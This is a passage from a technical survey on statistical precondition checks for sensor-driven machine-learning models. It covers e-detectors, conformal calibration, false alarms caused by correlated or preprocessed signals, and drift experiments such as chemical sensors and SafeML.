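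Mₜ = e^(0.5z − 0.125) × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1)

If the sensor reports once a second, a threshold of 3.6 million gives an average of at least 1,000 hours between false alarms. The estimated delay is ln(3,600,000)/0.125, or about 121 readings, regardless of when the shift begins. That is shorter than the sliding window's 165 readings, but the comparison favours the e-detector, which is given the direction and size of the shift in this example.

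A monitor can run for a long time on average before its first false alarm and still often raise one early. For example, a monitor that raises a false alarm within the first hour half the time would still average about 1,000 hours if it ran for about 2,000 hours the other half. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that e-detectors don't have this problem. With a threshold of b, the probability of a false alarm by time t is at most t/b, so the thermometer's monitor has at most a 0.1% chance of one in its first hour.

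### Thresholds from held-out data

All of these methods need a statistic whose distribution is known when nothing has changed. When no formula gives it, a designer can use held-out data from normal operation, as Signal in the Noise does with its calibration images. Ranking the live score among the held-out scores gives a conformal p-value. If s₁, …, sₙ are the scores of n calibration windows, s is the score of the live window and larger scores are more unusual, then

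p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s)/(n + 1)

If nothing has changed, the live score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. The probability that p is at most α is therefore at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores. This requires the windows to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution.

Suppose the designer of the pump's monitor computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for 999 saved windows from normal running. If four of them have a statistic at least as high as the live window's, the live window's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005, and it fails the test at the 1% level.

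With n calibration windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), here 0.001. To use a level of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, the designer would need about 3.6 million calibration windows, or 1,000 hours of recording at one window per second. In general, a designer who calibrates a monitor this way can't guarantee fewer than one false alarm in a given period without recording normal data for at least that long. Using a formula for the tail of the distribution avoids this requirement, but it assumes a shape that the data may not have.

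Bates and colleagues point out that conformal p-values are valid only on average over possible calibration sets, but a plant has just one. With 999 calibration windows and α at 1%, the true false-alarm rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. For the pump, that means 17 to 61 false alarms an hour instead of 36. Bates and colleagues construct larger p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but this makes the test somewhat less powerful.

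The shared calibration set also makes the p-values of different windows dependent. If its scores happen to be low, every live window looks slightly unusual. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the average false discovery rate. They also prove that Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of many p-values, exceeds its nominal false-alarm rate. With three times as many live points as calibration points, a test set at 5% has a false-alarm rate of 20.5%, and the rate approaches 50% as the live data grow.

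A threshold that is too strict can miss real shifts. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) argues that methods which only bound the false-alarm rate may operate far below the rate the user would accept, and so lose power unnecessarily. It instead sets thresholds by simulation to keep the false-alarm probability at a known, constant value at every step.

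### When the guarantee does not apply

*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) combines conformal p-values from vehicle camera images into a betting score that grows when many of the p-values are small. In a simulated emergency braking system, this method detected unfamiliar rain conditions in less than a second with very few false alarms. Successive images from a car are correlated, so the 1/α rule does not hold, and the paper instead uses a threshold that a designer can tune on data.

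Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor that relies on the rule anyway. They applied it to a Kalman filter that corrected forecasts of quantities such as weather, traffic and electricity use. The monitor ranked each normalised innovation squared against the previous 250, turned the ranks into p-values and bet on them, with an alarm threshold of 20. At most one run in 60 raised an alarm on simulated exchangeable scores. All 135 runs on the recorded streams did, compared with an expected maximum of about seven if the guarantee had held.

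Some of these alarms may have been correct, because the recorded streams may have contained real drift. Han and Qu therefore also ran the whole system on simulated data without drift, and all 60 runs raised alarms. This shows that the system's scores were not exchangeable even without drift, but not which part of the system was responsible. E-detectors did not solve the problem either, raising alarms in all 135 recorded runs even at a threshold of 100,000.

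The alarms also harmed the filter's performance. Each one triggered a response meant to make the filter adapt faster, but during a disturbance in the weather data this response raised the peak error to 12 times that of a filter without the monitor. On simulated data with drift, the filter adapted more slowly with the monitor than without it. Han and Qu recommend testing the deployed monitor on unchanged data and reporting the number of alarms. This is good advice for a precondition check too, since running the check on recorded normal data measures its actual false-alarm rate.

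### Thresholds based on the model's errors

An older approach sets the threshold from the model's mistakes instead of a false-alarm probability. SafeML compares a buffer of live data with the training data, using distances such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Anderson–Darling statistics. Its first versions gave no rule for choosing the buffer size or the threshold. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) proposed a rule for each in *Keep your Distance* and tried them in a driving simulator.

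They chose the buffer length with a power analysis, like the one above for a shift in the mean. They measured the difference between the training and test sets in standard deviations and computed how many samples a test would need to detect it. The largest number was 91, which they multiplied by a safety factor of 1.3 and rounded up to 120, or four seconds of simulation at 30 frames a second.

To set the threshold, they started with the distance between the training data and the points that the classifier got wrong. They raised this value in steps of 0.1 standard deviations and counted correct and false alarms at each step. An alarm was correct if the classifier got every point in the batch wrong, and false if it got 80% right. With simulated drivers of moderate caution, they found a suitable threshold for every distance measure except Kolmogorov–Smirnov. With dangerous drivers, the balance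 between correct and false alarms was much worse.

Basing the threshold on the model's errors ties the alarm to what the user cares about and makes a harmless shift less likely to trigger it. But the comparison leaves out batches between 0% and 80% accuracy, which are the hardest to classify and probably include most of the gradual failures that a monitor has to catch. The threshold also reflects only the errors that occurred during development, so a new kind of fault could make the model wrong at a smaller distance from the training data without triggering the alarm.

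## False alarms and missed shifts with non-Gaussian, correlated and preprocessed signals

The false-alarm rates calculated so far assume independent readings, and a normality test also assumes that the readings are normal when nothing has changed. Real sensor signals often violate both assumptions. Preprocessing can make these violations worse and can remove the change that the test should detect.

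### Healthy signals that are not normal

A machine with several operating modes mixes several distributions in one window, as the two-position valve does. The modes can have the same mean and differ only in spread. Suppose a motor runs at light load for half a window and at heavy load for the other half. Its vibration is normally distributed with the same mean at both loads, but the standard deviation is 1 at light load and 2 at heavy load. The kurtosis of the whole window is 3 × (1 + 16)/2 divided by 2.5², or 4.08. The Jarque–Bera statistic then reaches its 5% critical value at about 123 readings.

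Raïssi (2017), in *Testing normality for unconditionally heteroscedastic macroeconomic variables*, found the ordinary Jarque–Bera test inadequate for inflation figures whose variance changes over the years. One remedy is to estimate the changing variance by smoothing and divide it out. Raïssi shows that this works in very long series, but the false-alarm rate can still be noticeably wrong in economic series of the usual length. The remedy has another drawback for a sensor monitor, because dividing by a variance estimated from live data also removes a real change in spread.

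Saturation shortens the tails. If a sensor's range ends two standard deviations on either side of the mean, about 2.3% of normal readings pile up at each limit. The kurtosis falls to 2.45, which is enough for the Jarque–Bera statistic to reach its critical value at about 480 readings.

Quantisation, the rounding of readings to fixed steps, affects the Lilliefors test much more than Jarque–Bera. Suppose a thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and are rounded to the nearest quarter of a degree. About a fifth of them then equal the mean exactly, so the empirical distribution function jumps there and lies up to 0.099 from the normal curve. The Lilliefors critical value falls to 0.099 at about 80 readings. In the pump's window of 42,000 readings, a step of just over 2% of the standard deviation would be enough to reach the critical value. Jarque–Bera hardly responds,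 because even the thermometer's coarse rounding changes the kurtosis by less than 0.001.

Adding uniform random noise one step wide to each reading fills in the jumps and reduces the thermometer's gap to less than 0.01. Comparing the window with a reference sample from the same sensor is usually simpler, since rounding affects both in the same way. Tied values make the usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov critical value slightly too high, so the false alarm rate falls below α and the test loses some power.

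Quantities with a natural limit, such as relative humidity or signal energy, often have a skewed distribution. For example, the power of normal noise at a single frequency follows an exponential distribution, with a skewness of 2 and a kurtosis of 9. A designer can transform such readings before testing them. Taking the cube root of the noise power reduces the skewness to 0.17 and the kurtosis to 2.73, which is close to normal, but the Jarque–Bera statistic still reaches its rejection threshold at about 770 readings.

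A transformation can also hide a shift. Taking logarithms turns a lognormal signal into a normal one. If the sensor then loses half its sensitivity, log(x/2) = log x − log 2, so the transformed readings change only by a constant, which does not affect the result of a normality test. If the designer refits the transformation to each window, it will adapt to the change of shape the test is meant to detect. The designer should therefore fit it once, on training data, and compare the transformed readings with a fixed distribution.

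### Long windows reject trivial departures

Suppose that a sensor's readings are symmetric with a kurtosis of 3.1, an excess of 0.1 over the normal value. Jarque–Bera then reaches its 5% limit when

n × 0.1²/24 = 5.99

or at about 14,400 readings. A sensor that reports 100 times a second produces that many in 144 seconds. More than half of such windows would fail, although the distribution function of the readings differs from a normal curve by only about 0.002 at its widest point.

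The objection goes back to the statistician Joseph Berkson. The econometrics software company Estima explains in its documentation that real data usually have bounds and a normal distribution has none, so no real data are exactly normal and a large enough sample will show it. Its example is a t distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, which looks almost identical to a normal distribution. The excess kurtosis is 6/46, or 0.13, so the Jarque–Bera statistic reaches its rejection threshold at about 8,500 readings. Comparisons with training data have the same weakness, since no two periods of operation are exactly alike.

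Lowering α only delays the problem. A better reply is to decide how large a departure matters and test for that. Suppose the designer will tolerate a gap of up to δ between the live and training distributions. The observed Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D can exceed the true gap only by sampling error, which is greater than 1.358/√n in at most 5% of windows. An alarm limit of

δ + 1.358/√n

therefore keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 5% for every tolerable shift. With δ at 0.02 and 14,400 readings, the limit is 0.031, and a longer window brings it closer to 0.02 but never below.

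Choosing δ is difficult. The designer can gradually distort stored recordings and note the gap at which the model's accuracy drops, but that gap depends on the type of distortion. With δ at 0.02, the test would tolerate interference that turns 1% of readings into large spikes, even if the spikes ruined the model's output. A tolerance on the kurtosis would catch the spikes but miss other changes.

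### Why correlated readings raise false alarms

Fast sensors often report nearly the same value twice in a row, because the physical quantity has had no time to change. The simplest model of this is a first-order autoregressive signal,

xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where εₜ is independent noise and the coefficient φ is the correlation between neighbouring readings. Readings k steps apart have correlation φᵏ.

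Positive correlation makes the average of a window vary more, because the readings tend to be high or low together. For a long window, the variance of the average is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times its value for independent readings. With φ = 0.9 this factor is 19, so 1,000 readings estimate the mean about as precisely as 53 independent ones. The usual test statistic then has a standard deviation of √19, or 4.36, instead of 1, so it falls outside ±1.96 in about 65% of windows when nothing has changed.

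Correlation affects normality tests less, but still badly. For a normal signal of this kind, it multiplies the variance of the skewness by (1 + φ³)/(1 − φ³), or 6.4, and the variance of the kurtosis by (1 + φ⁴)/(1 − φ⁴), or 4.8. In long windows, a Jarque–Bera test at the 5% level therefore raises false alarms about 58% of the time. Collecting more readings does not help, because these factors stay the same.

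Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2011), in *Goodness-of-fit tests with dependent observations*, show that dependence between observations reduces the effective number of independent observations in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests. They also show that the tests are no longer distribution-free, because the critical values depend on how readings at every time lag relate to each other. A single table of critical values therefore can't be used for every machine. When they allowed for the long-lasting dependence in stock returns, the tests accepted proposed distributions substantially more often than with the ordinary critical values.

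Spatial correlation also raises false-alarm rates. In *A Neural Network-Based Approach to Normality Testing for Dependent Data*, Kim, Genton and colleagues (2023) simulated normal values on a 60 by 60 grid and found that the false-alarm rates of the Shapiro–Wilk, Lilliefors, Anderson–Darling and Jarque–Bera tests all rose as values were correlated over longer distances. They point out that in the extreme case of perfect correlation, every value would be the same, so there would be no way to judge the shape of the distribution.

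Some normality tests allow for correlation, and *An R Package for Normality in Stationary Processes* (Alonzo Matamoros and Nieto-Reyes, 2020) provides software for four of them. The Lobato–Velasco test, the closest to Jarque–Bera, estimates the autocorrelations from the data and uses them to correct the variances of the skewness and kurtosis. Kim and colleagues instead feed the four ordinary test statistics, along with the skewness and kurtosis, into a small neural network, with an alarm limit that depends on the estimated range of the correlation. The false-alarm rate stayed near 5% when they assumed the right kind of correlation, but was much worse when they assumed the wrong smoothness.

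### Synthetic streams and real ones

Many simulations of shift detectors leave out correlation over time. In *CaDrift*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) used the Ljung–Box test to look for autocorrelation over 20 time lags in three popular generators of artificial data streams. They found none in any variable of the SEA and Sine streams. In RandomRBF, two of the four features showed some, with p-values just above 0.01. In two real datasets, on electricity markets and weather, every variable showed autocorrelation, with p-values below 0.001. A detector that keeps its nominal false-alarm rate on SEA or Sine may therefore not keep it on sensor data from a machine.

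Some of that autocorrelation may come from shifts. Liu, Hao and colleagues (2025) show in *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* that jumps in the mean produce apparent autocorrelation even when the noise is independent. A designer who measures autocorrelation on a recording that contains a shift may therefore treat the shift as normal behaviour.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, tried to separate the two on recorded electricity and airline data. Their detectors monitor a classifier's recall and specificity (the shares of positive and negative cases it gets right), so they need the true labels. Prati and de Faria shuffled the data and set the alarm thresholds so that about 5% of unchanged runs would raise an alarm. With the same thresholds and the data in their original order, between 68% and 99% of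 runs raised an alarm.

They then estimated how correlation affected the variance of the statistics and corrected the statistics for it. The table gives the results for one detector. Power is the share of runs in which the detector detected an artificial corruption of the inputs.

| Dataset | False alarms before | False alarms after | Power before | Power after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 99% | 22–25% | 91–97% | 9–29% |
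| Airlines | 73–78% | 45–51% | 91–95% | 60–81% |

Prati and de Faria attribute part of the false alarms to correlation and the rest to real drift. Their correction for correlation depended heavily on how they estimated it. When they used only the first 600 steps, the estimate missed long-lasting correlation and the false-alarm rate stayed at 56% to 74%. When they did not first remove slow changes in the average, both the false-alarm rate and the power fell almost to zero. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order also removed the false alarms but left almost no power. These rates are for tests on a classifier's performance, so they don't apply to tests on raw vibration or temperature readings, but thresholds from shuffled readings would fail there for the same reason.

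### Thinning, block resampling and whitening

Thinning keeps only every kth reading so that those left are nearly independent. The table shows its effect on a test of the mean at the 5% level, for a window of 1,000 readings with φ = 0.9.

| Readings kept | Number left | Correlation between neighbours | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.90 | 65% |
| Every 5th | 200 | 0.59 | 32% |
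| Every 10th | 100 | 0.35 | 17% |
| Every 20th | 50 | 0.12 | 8% |
| Every 30th | 33 | 0.04 | 6% |

Thinning discards some information. A test on all 1,000 readings, with its limit corrected for the correlation, detects a shift of about 0.44 standard deviations with 90% probability. After thinning to 33 readings, the shift must be about 0.59 standard deviations for the same probability of detection. If the 1,000 readings were independent, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations would be enough.

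Thinning can also distort periodic signals. The interference on the bridge thermometer described earlier repeated every ten readings. Keeping every tenth reading would sample the interference at the same point in every cycle and turn it into a constant offset.

Block resampling keeps all the readings and estimates how much the test statistic should vary. Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test*, cut the series into short overlapping blocks, draw blocks at random and join them into an artificial series of the original length. This preserves the order within each block, and therefore the short-range correlation. They generate 1,000 such series, refit the proposed distribution to each, and recompute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic with a correction for the mismatch already present in the data. The p-value is the share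 of these statistics that exceed the one from the original series.

They tested the method on 10,000 simulated series for each setting. For normal data at the 5% level, the false-alarm rates were as follows.

| Readings | φ = 0.383 | φ = 0.707 | φ = 0.924 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8% | 7.3% | 17.1% |
| 200 | 5.5% | 6.9% | 17.3% |
| 400 | 4.9% | 5.9% | 14.2% |
| 800 | 4.8% | 6.2% | 12.2% |

The method works well for moderate correlation but not for the strong correlation common in fast sensor data. The block length was the cube root of the number of readings, rounded up, or ten for a series of 800. With φ = 0.924, readings ten steps apart still have a correlation of about 0.45, so joining unrelated blocks destroys much of the dependence. An automatic rule for choosing the length did not solve this and sometimes chose blocks longer than the series. Power also fell as positive correlation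 increased. Chandy and colleagues recommend at least 400 readings when correlation is moderate. Their method tests one sample against a family of distributions, and they leave comparing two samples to future work.

A monitor with plenty of recordings can instead take its alarm limit from calibration windows of normal operation, as in the previous section, keeping the readings in each window in order so that correlation within a window affects calibration and live windows equally. The calibration windows should be far enough apart to be nearly independent and should cover all the machine's normal operating conditions.

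Whitening removes the correlation before the test. The designer fits an autoregressive model to training data and tests the residuals, eₜ = xₜ − φxₜ₋₁, instead of the raw readings, much as one would test a Kalman filter's innovations. If the model is right, the residuals are independent and the ordinary critical values apply.

When testing for a change of mean, whitening restores the false-alarm rate but cannot recover the information lost to correlation. With φ = 0.9 and the signal's standard deviation set to 1, a shift of 1 in the signal's mean moves the residuals' mean by only 0.1, while their standard deviation falls to 0.44. The smallest shift the test can detect with 90% probability in 1,000 readings is still about 0.44 standard deviations of the signal.

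Whitening does help detect a change in the shape of the noise distribution. Each reading in an autoregressive signal is a weighted sum of many past noise values, so the signal is closer to normal than the noise. If the noise has an excess kurtosis of 3, the signal's is only 0.31 at φ = 0.9. Whitening the signal gives residuals that recover the original 3. *Residual-Based Tests for Normality in Autoregressions* (2000) extends the mathematical justification for using Jarque–Bera on residuals to include some models of series that wander without a fixed mean. In *Normality Tests for Dependent Data*, Psaradakis and Vávra (2020) instead test the original signal, using critical values from artificial series generated by an autoregressive model.

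Residuals with zero autocorrelation can still depend on each other, for example when large values of either sign tend to follow each other. *Distribution of residual autocorrelations for multiplicative seasonal ARMA models* (2019) finds that standard whiteness tests reject far too often in such cases. In the stock returns that Chandy and colleagues analysed, neighbouring values had almost no correlation, but the p-value still depended on the method. For a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, their block test gave a p-value of 0.061, while two methods that ignore dependence gave 0.022 and 0.014.

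The whitening model should not adapt to each live window, or it may absorb the shift. Subtracting a separate average from each of many short stretches of data creates artificial correlation. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, this made standard autocorrelation tests fail even when the subtraction used the exact times of all the mean shifts.

Liu and colleagues check for correlated noise without estimating the means. They define Tₕ as the sum of squared differences between readings h steps apart. A single jump of size d in the mean adds about d² to T₁, 2d² to T₂ and 3d² to T₃, so the jump's contribution cancels in T₁ − 2T₂ + T₃. This combination averages zero for independent noise, and many kinds of autocorrelation move it away from zero. The method requires the mean to stay constant for at least a few readings between jumps. A designer could use it to check whether a recording with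 frequent changes of level really has correlated noise.

### How preprocessing hides changes

Preprocessing often begins by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. A shift in the live data remains visible if these values come from the training data. If they are computed from each live window instead, every window has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The thermometer's rise from 20 to 23 degrees then disappears, and even a comparison with a reference sample can detect only changes in the distribution's shape.

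This isn't always a mistake. If the pump's network also receives windows standardised in this way, a pure loss of sensitivity can't affect its output, so an alarm would be unnecessary. But a real loss of sensitivity usually leaves the amplifier's electrical noise unchanged. Standardising then amplifies that noise along with the weakened signal, so the network receives noisier recordings than those it was trained on.

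Averaging makes almost any signal look more normal. The average of k independent readings has 1/k of their excess kurtosis and 1/√k of their skewness. Uniformly distributed readings have an excess kurtosis of −1.2, so averages of 12 have only −0.1, and the Jarque–Bera test would need about 14,400 of these averages to reject normality. The same averaging reduces the excess kurtosis of an impulsive bearing signal from 3 to 0.25. Averaging may therefore remove the sign of damage that a network relies on, while making the window more likely to pass a normality test.

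Kim and colleagues saw this effect in simulated global temperatures. After removing seasonal patterns and correlation in time, they tested each of 1,032 months for normality at several levels of spatial averaging. Their neural network rejected normality in 99.4% of months with all 8,192 locations, 84.5% with 512 spatial averages and 22.7% with 32 averages. Part of this fall must come from lower statistical power, since the last test used only 32 values per month.

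A moving average also adds correlation. Two neighbouring averages of 12 readings share 11 of them, so their correlation is about 0.92 even if the original readings were independent. A window of 1,000 smoothed readings carries about as much information on the mean as 83 independent ones, so a test of the mean at the 5% level that treats them as independent raises false alarms about 57% of the time. Averaging separate groups of 12 avoids this extra correlation but leaves only 83 values.

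A linear filter leaves a normal signal normal but changes its correlation. If the pump's software removes everything above 1,000 hertz, one second of vibration contains roughly 2,000 independent values, although the window still has 42,000 readings. A test run after this filter can't detect damage that shows up only above 1,000 hertz. A filter that removes low frequencies also removes any constant offset, so a test run after it can't detect an offset in the accelerometer.

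Differencing replaces each reading with its change from the previous one. For an autoregressive signal with φ = 0.9, this nearly removes the correlation, leaving −0.05 between neighbouring differences. However, a sudden lasting offset then appears in only one difference. If the readings are independent, differencing introduces a correlation of −0.5 between neighbouring differences. It also hides skewness, because the difference between two independent readings from the same distribution has a symmetric distribution.

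Clipping replaces readings outside a set range with the nearest limit. Suppose the software clips the thermometer's readings at 21.5 degrees, three standard deviations above the training mean. After the rise to 23 degrees, every reading is 21.5 in about 93% of 50-reading windows. A comparison with the training distribution detects this easily, but a normality test gives an undefined result because it divides by the standard deviation, which is zero. The precondition check must count an undefined result as a failure, because a program that only tests whether the p-value is below α may accept the window.

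### Where in the pipeline to test

Software can also cause a shift. Suppose the developers averaged groups of four readings before training, but the live software skips this step. If the noise is independent, its standard deviation is twice as large in the live input as in the training data. A test on the raw readings still passes, because the sensor and the machine have not changed. Wrong units, a different sampling rate or a different way of filling in missing readings can have similar effects.

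The exact numbers that the model receives are the most relevant data for deciding whether to use its output. The reference sample should be the training inputs, saved after preprocessing. A test that preprocesses its own copy of the live data can miss an error in the model's copy.

Raw readings are still useful because they reveal saturation, offsets and loss of sensitivity before preprocessing can hide them. If the raw readings fail the test and the model's input passes, preprocessing may have removed a harmless change or hidden a harmful one, so someone should inspect the sensor. If only the model's input fails, the software is the first thing to check.

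An engineer can find some software errors without statistics by running a stored raw recording through the live software and comparing the result, number by number, with the model input saved during training. Any difference beyond rounding is an error, however small its effect on the histogram.

### Channels that change only in relation to each other

Suppose a technician swaps the cables of two similar accelerometers. Each channel's histogram may look the same as before, so testing each channel separately can miss the shift. But the swapped channels now relate differently to the other channels, and a network that compares channels may give wrong answers.

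*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) simulates changes of mean, variance and covariance in 100 channels that were independent and standard normal in training. It compares Bonferroni-corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each channel with methods that analyze all the channels together.

The joint methods divide the training, reference and live data into small batches. They measure the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a live batch, then use a paired t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average. This takes much less computation than a permutation test on all the data. One version measures distance with maximum mean discrepancy and another with an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

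The table gives the percentage of 100 simulations in which each method missed the change, from the smallest change to the largest.

| Change in all channels | Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests | Batched mean discrepancy | Batched Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises to 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 96, 85, 25, 1 | 94, 95, 98, 91 |
| Variance rises to 1.005, 1.01, 1.05, 1.10 | 98, 95, 0, 0 | 97, 96, 83, 8 | 69, 16, 0, 0 |
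| Correlation rises to 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 | 91, 93, 98, 99 | 63, 40, 3, 3 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |

The paper lists a mean of 1 for the variance and covariance cases. This is almost certainly a misprint for 0, because the separate tests detected a mean of 0.01 every time and could not have missed a mean of 1.

No single channel changes when only the covariance does, so the separate tests flagged the covariance changes no more often than they raised false alarms, and more data would not have helped. Tan and colleagues gave each method the same computing budget, which allowed the separate tests 87,900 readings per channel in each dataset and the two batched methods only 10,000. This favours the separate tests on changes of mean. When every method had 5,000 readings, the separate tests missed the smallest change of mean in 91% of simulations and the second smallest in 48%. They still missed 95% of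 the covariance changes, compared with 30%, 6%, 0% and 0% for the batched Kullback–Leibler method.

No method was best for every change, so Tan and colleagues also trained classifiers to combine the results. The best classifier was right in 71.4% of cases and the best single method in 57.5%. But the training examples had the same kinds and sizes of change as the test cases, and plants rarely have such a collection of past shifts.

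Engineers can sometimes detect a joint change by adding one well-chosen channel, such as the average of all the others. In these simulations, all pairs of channels became correlated by the same amount. With a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the average over all 100 channels becomes 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times as large. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on that average alone would reach its 5% critical value at about 45 readings. This works because all the correlations have the same sign. If some rose and others fell, the variance of the average might not change, and the designer would need to test the whole covariance matrix or a suitable set of differences between channels.

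The correlation between successive readings in one channel can also change while their distribution stays the same. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a test on the histogram cannot detect the change, but the variance of the residuals from a whitening model fixed at φ = 0.9 rises from 0.19 to 0.91 times that of the signal.

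## Experiments on recorded sensor data and gradual drift

Most of the simulated shifts so far happen suddenly, between one window and the next. An ageing sensor drifts over months or years, and whether a test detects the drift depends mainly on which data the designer compares each window with.

### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference is a sample of training data that stays the same while the monitor runs. A moving reference is recent live data, such as the previous window. Suppose a sensor's mean reading rises by 0.01 standard deviations per window, each window has 42 independent readings, and the monitor tests the mean at the 5% level. With the training mean as the reference, the shift is 0.3 standard deviations at window 30, where about half of windows fail the test, 0.5 at window 50, where 90% fail, and 3 at window 300, where practically all fail.

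Neighbouring windows never differ by more than 0.01 standard deviations on average. A test that compares each window with the previous one raises about 15 alarms in 300 windows, the same as it would for a sensor that does not drift. To detect a difference of 0.01 standard deviations with 90% probability, the test would need about 210,000 readings in each window.

A longer memory helps only up to a point. Suppose the monitor updates its reference mean after every window, moving it a fraction λ of the way towards the newest window's mean. If the gap between the two is g, the update leaves (1 − λ)g, and the drift then adds its usual step c. The gap stops growing when

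g = (1 − λ)g + c, or g = c/λ

With c = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the gap never exceeds 0.1 standard deviations, however far the sensor has drifted since training. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 1,100 readings per window. Updating the reference only with windows that pass the test does not solve the problem, because slowly drifting windows nearly always pass. Comparing each window with the one 50 windows earlier works better. A steady drift then produces a constant difference of 0.5 standard deviations, which a test can detect with 84 readings per window.

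For a precondition check, the reference should normally change only when the model changes, because the model's accuracy depends on how far the live data are from its training data, not on their distance from last week's data. However, a check with a fixed reference eventually flags every ageing sensor, including those whose drift leaves the model accurate enough. The tolerance described in the previous section postpones this. For example, allowing a gap of 0.1 between the distribution functions accepts a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations, which this drift takes 25 windows to reach.

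A designer can also run both comparisons. A jump should trigger both alarms, while a slow drift should trigger only the one with the fixed reference, so the technician gets a first clue about the cause.

### A moving reference in use

*Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts* (Marinova, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses a moving reference to decide when to send a small networked device a new model. The device classifies images as normal or anomalous and sends the most suspicious ones to a server, which keeps training its own copy of the model. The server scores how unusual each image is and compares the current batch's scores with those of the previous batch. It calculates a p-value by shuffling images between the two batches, and sends the device a new model if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

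The experimenters added abrupt changes in noise, fog, frost or brightness to two public collections of photographs. The server detected 39 of 54 shifts in one collection and 51 of 73 in the other, with 35 and 47 false alarms. False alarms occurred in 5.0% and 5.1% of the unchanged batches, which is close to the test's significance level. Because shifts were rare, almost half of all alarms were false.

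The missed shifts, 28% and 30% of the total, show another weakness of comparing neighbouring batches. Only the first batch after a jump differs from its predecessor, so if the test misses it, later comparisons are between shifted batches and cannot reveal the jump. With a fixed reference, every later batch would still differ from the reference. If each batch had an independent 72% chance of detection, two batches would be enough to detect 92% of shifts.

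Marinova and colleagues also measured the model's error, using an average F1 score. The device performed nearly as well as one that received a new model after every batch, though it received less than a tenth as many updates. Sending the same number of updates at random times gave worse results. A false alarm in this system causes one unnecessary transmission, so a 5% rate is easy to accept. The study covers only abrupt shifts. A gradual drift could do much more harm, because the server might seldom send an update while the device's model became steadily more out of date.

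### Chemical sensors over ten batches

Hao and Chan applied their e-processes, described in the section on significance levels, to data from sensors that really had changed. They used a public dataset of 13,910 measurements from 16 chemical sensors exposed to six gases at various concentrations. The dataset has ten batches in chronological order, and each measurement consists of 128 numbers describing the sensors' response.

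A direct comparison of early and late batches would mostly show differences in the gases and concentrations tested. One gas is missing from batches 4 and 5, and a higher concentration of the same gas produces a stronger response even from a sensor that has not drifted. The analysis therefore has to remove the effects of gas and concentration before it tests for drift.

Batches 1 to 3 served as a fixed reference. Hao and Chan split them at random into a half for fitting a model, a quarter for calibration and a quarter as a control. They reduced the 128 numbers to eight principal components, which are the combinations that vary most. For each gas and component, they then fitted the expected response

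P = a + bL + cL², with L = ln(1 + concentration)

and divided the difference between the actual and expected response by its standard deviation for that gas. The average absolute value over the eight components is the drift score.

They selected up to three measurements of each gas from each later batch, 120 in total, and paired each one with a calibration measurement of the same gas. If the later measurement had the higher score, they entered a random number between 0.5 and 1 into the test. Otherwise, they entered one between 0 and 0.5. Without drift, both results are equally likely, so the numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as the e-process requires.

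In the main run, at the 5% level, the e-process raised an alarm at observation 17, early in batch 5. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with alpha spending raised one at observation 88, in batch 9. Pairing the scores delays the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Even if the later score is higher in every pair, the gap between the observed and uniform distributions is only about 0.5, and at observation 17 the test needs a gap of about 0.52 to raise an alarm. By observation 88 it needs about 0.27, which it reaches if the later score is higher in roughly 77% of pairs.

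The result depends on the random split and pairing, so Hao and Chan repeated the analysis 1,000 times. The e-process detected the shift in 91.4% of runs and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in 76%. Their average alarm times were 69.4 and 98.1, respectively, counting runs without an alarm as 120. The e-process was faster on average, but an alarm at observation 17 was unusually early. Averaging separate e-processes for the eight components raised the detection rate slightly, to 94.0%. In the main run, the sixth and seventh components contributed most of the evidence, so an engineer could start by examining those two.

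None of the tests raised an alarm on the control measurements. This is limited evidence that false alarms would be rare in practice, because the control and calibration data came from a random split of the same three batches. The control therefore didn't test for ordinary differences between batches, which could cause false alarms.

The method also works only if the gas and its concentration are known, and for a sensor in service these are usually the values the model is supposed to predict. A plant could use the method during scheduled calibration, when a technician exposes the sensor to a known gas, but not to check every window. Hao and Chan did not measure how much the drift affected a gas-recognition model, so their alarms do not show when such a model would have become unreliable.

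### SafeML and accuracy estimates without labels

SafeML is an attempt to relate the distance between distributions to the model's error. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues described the original version in *SafeML* in 2020. During training, the system stores the empirical distribution of each feature for each class. In operation, it collects a buffer of live inputs, groups them by the class the model predicts and measures how far each group is from the stored distribution. If the distance is small, the system accepts the model's predictions. If it is intermediate, the system collects more data, and if it is large, the system hands control to a person or another system.

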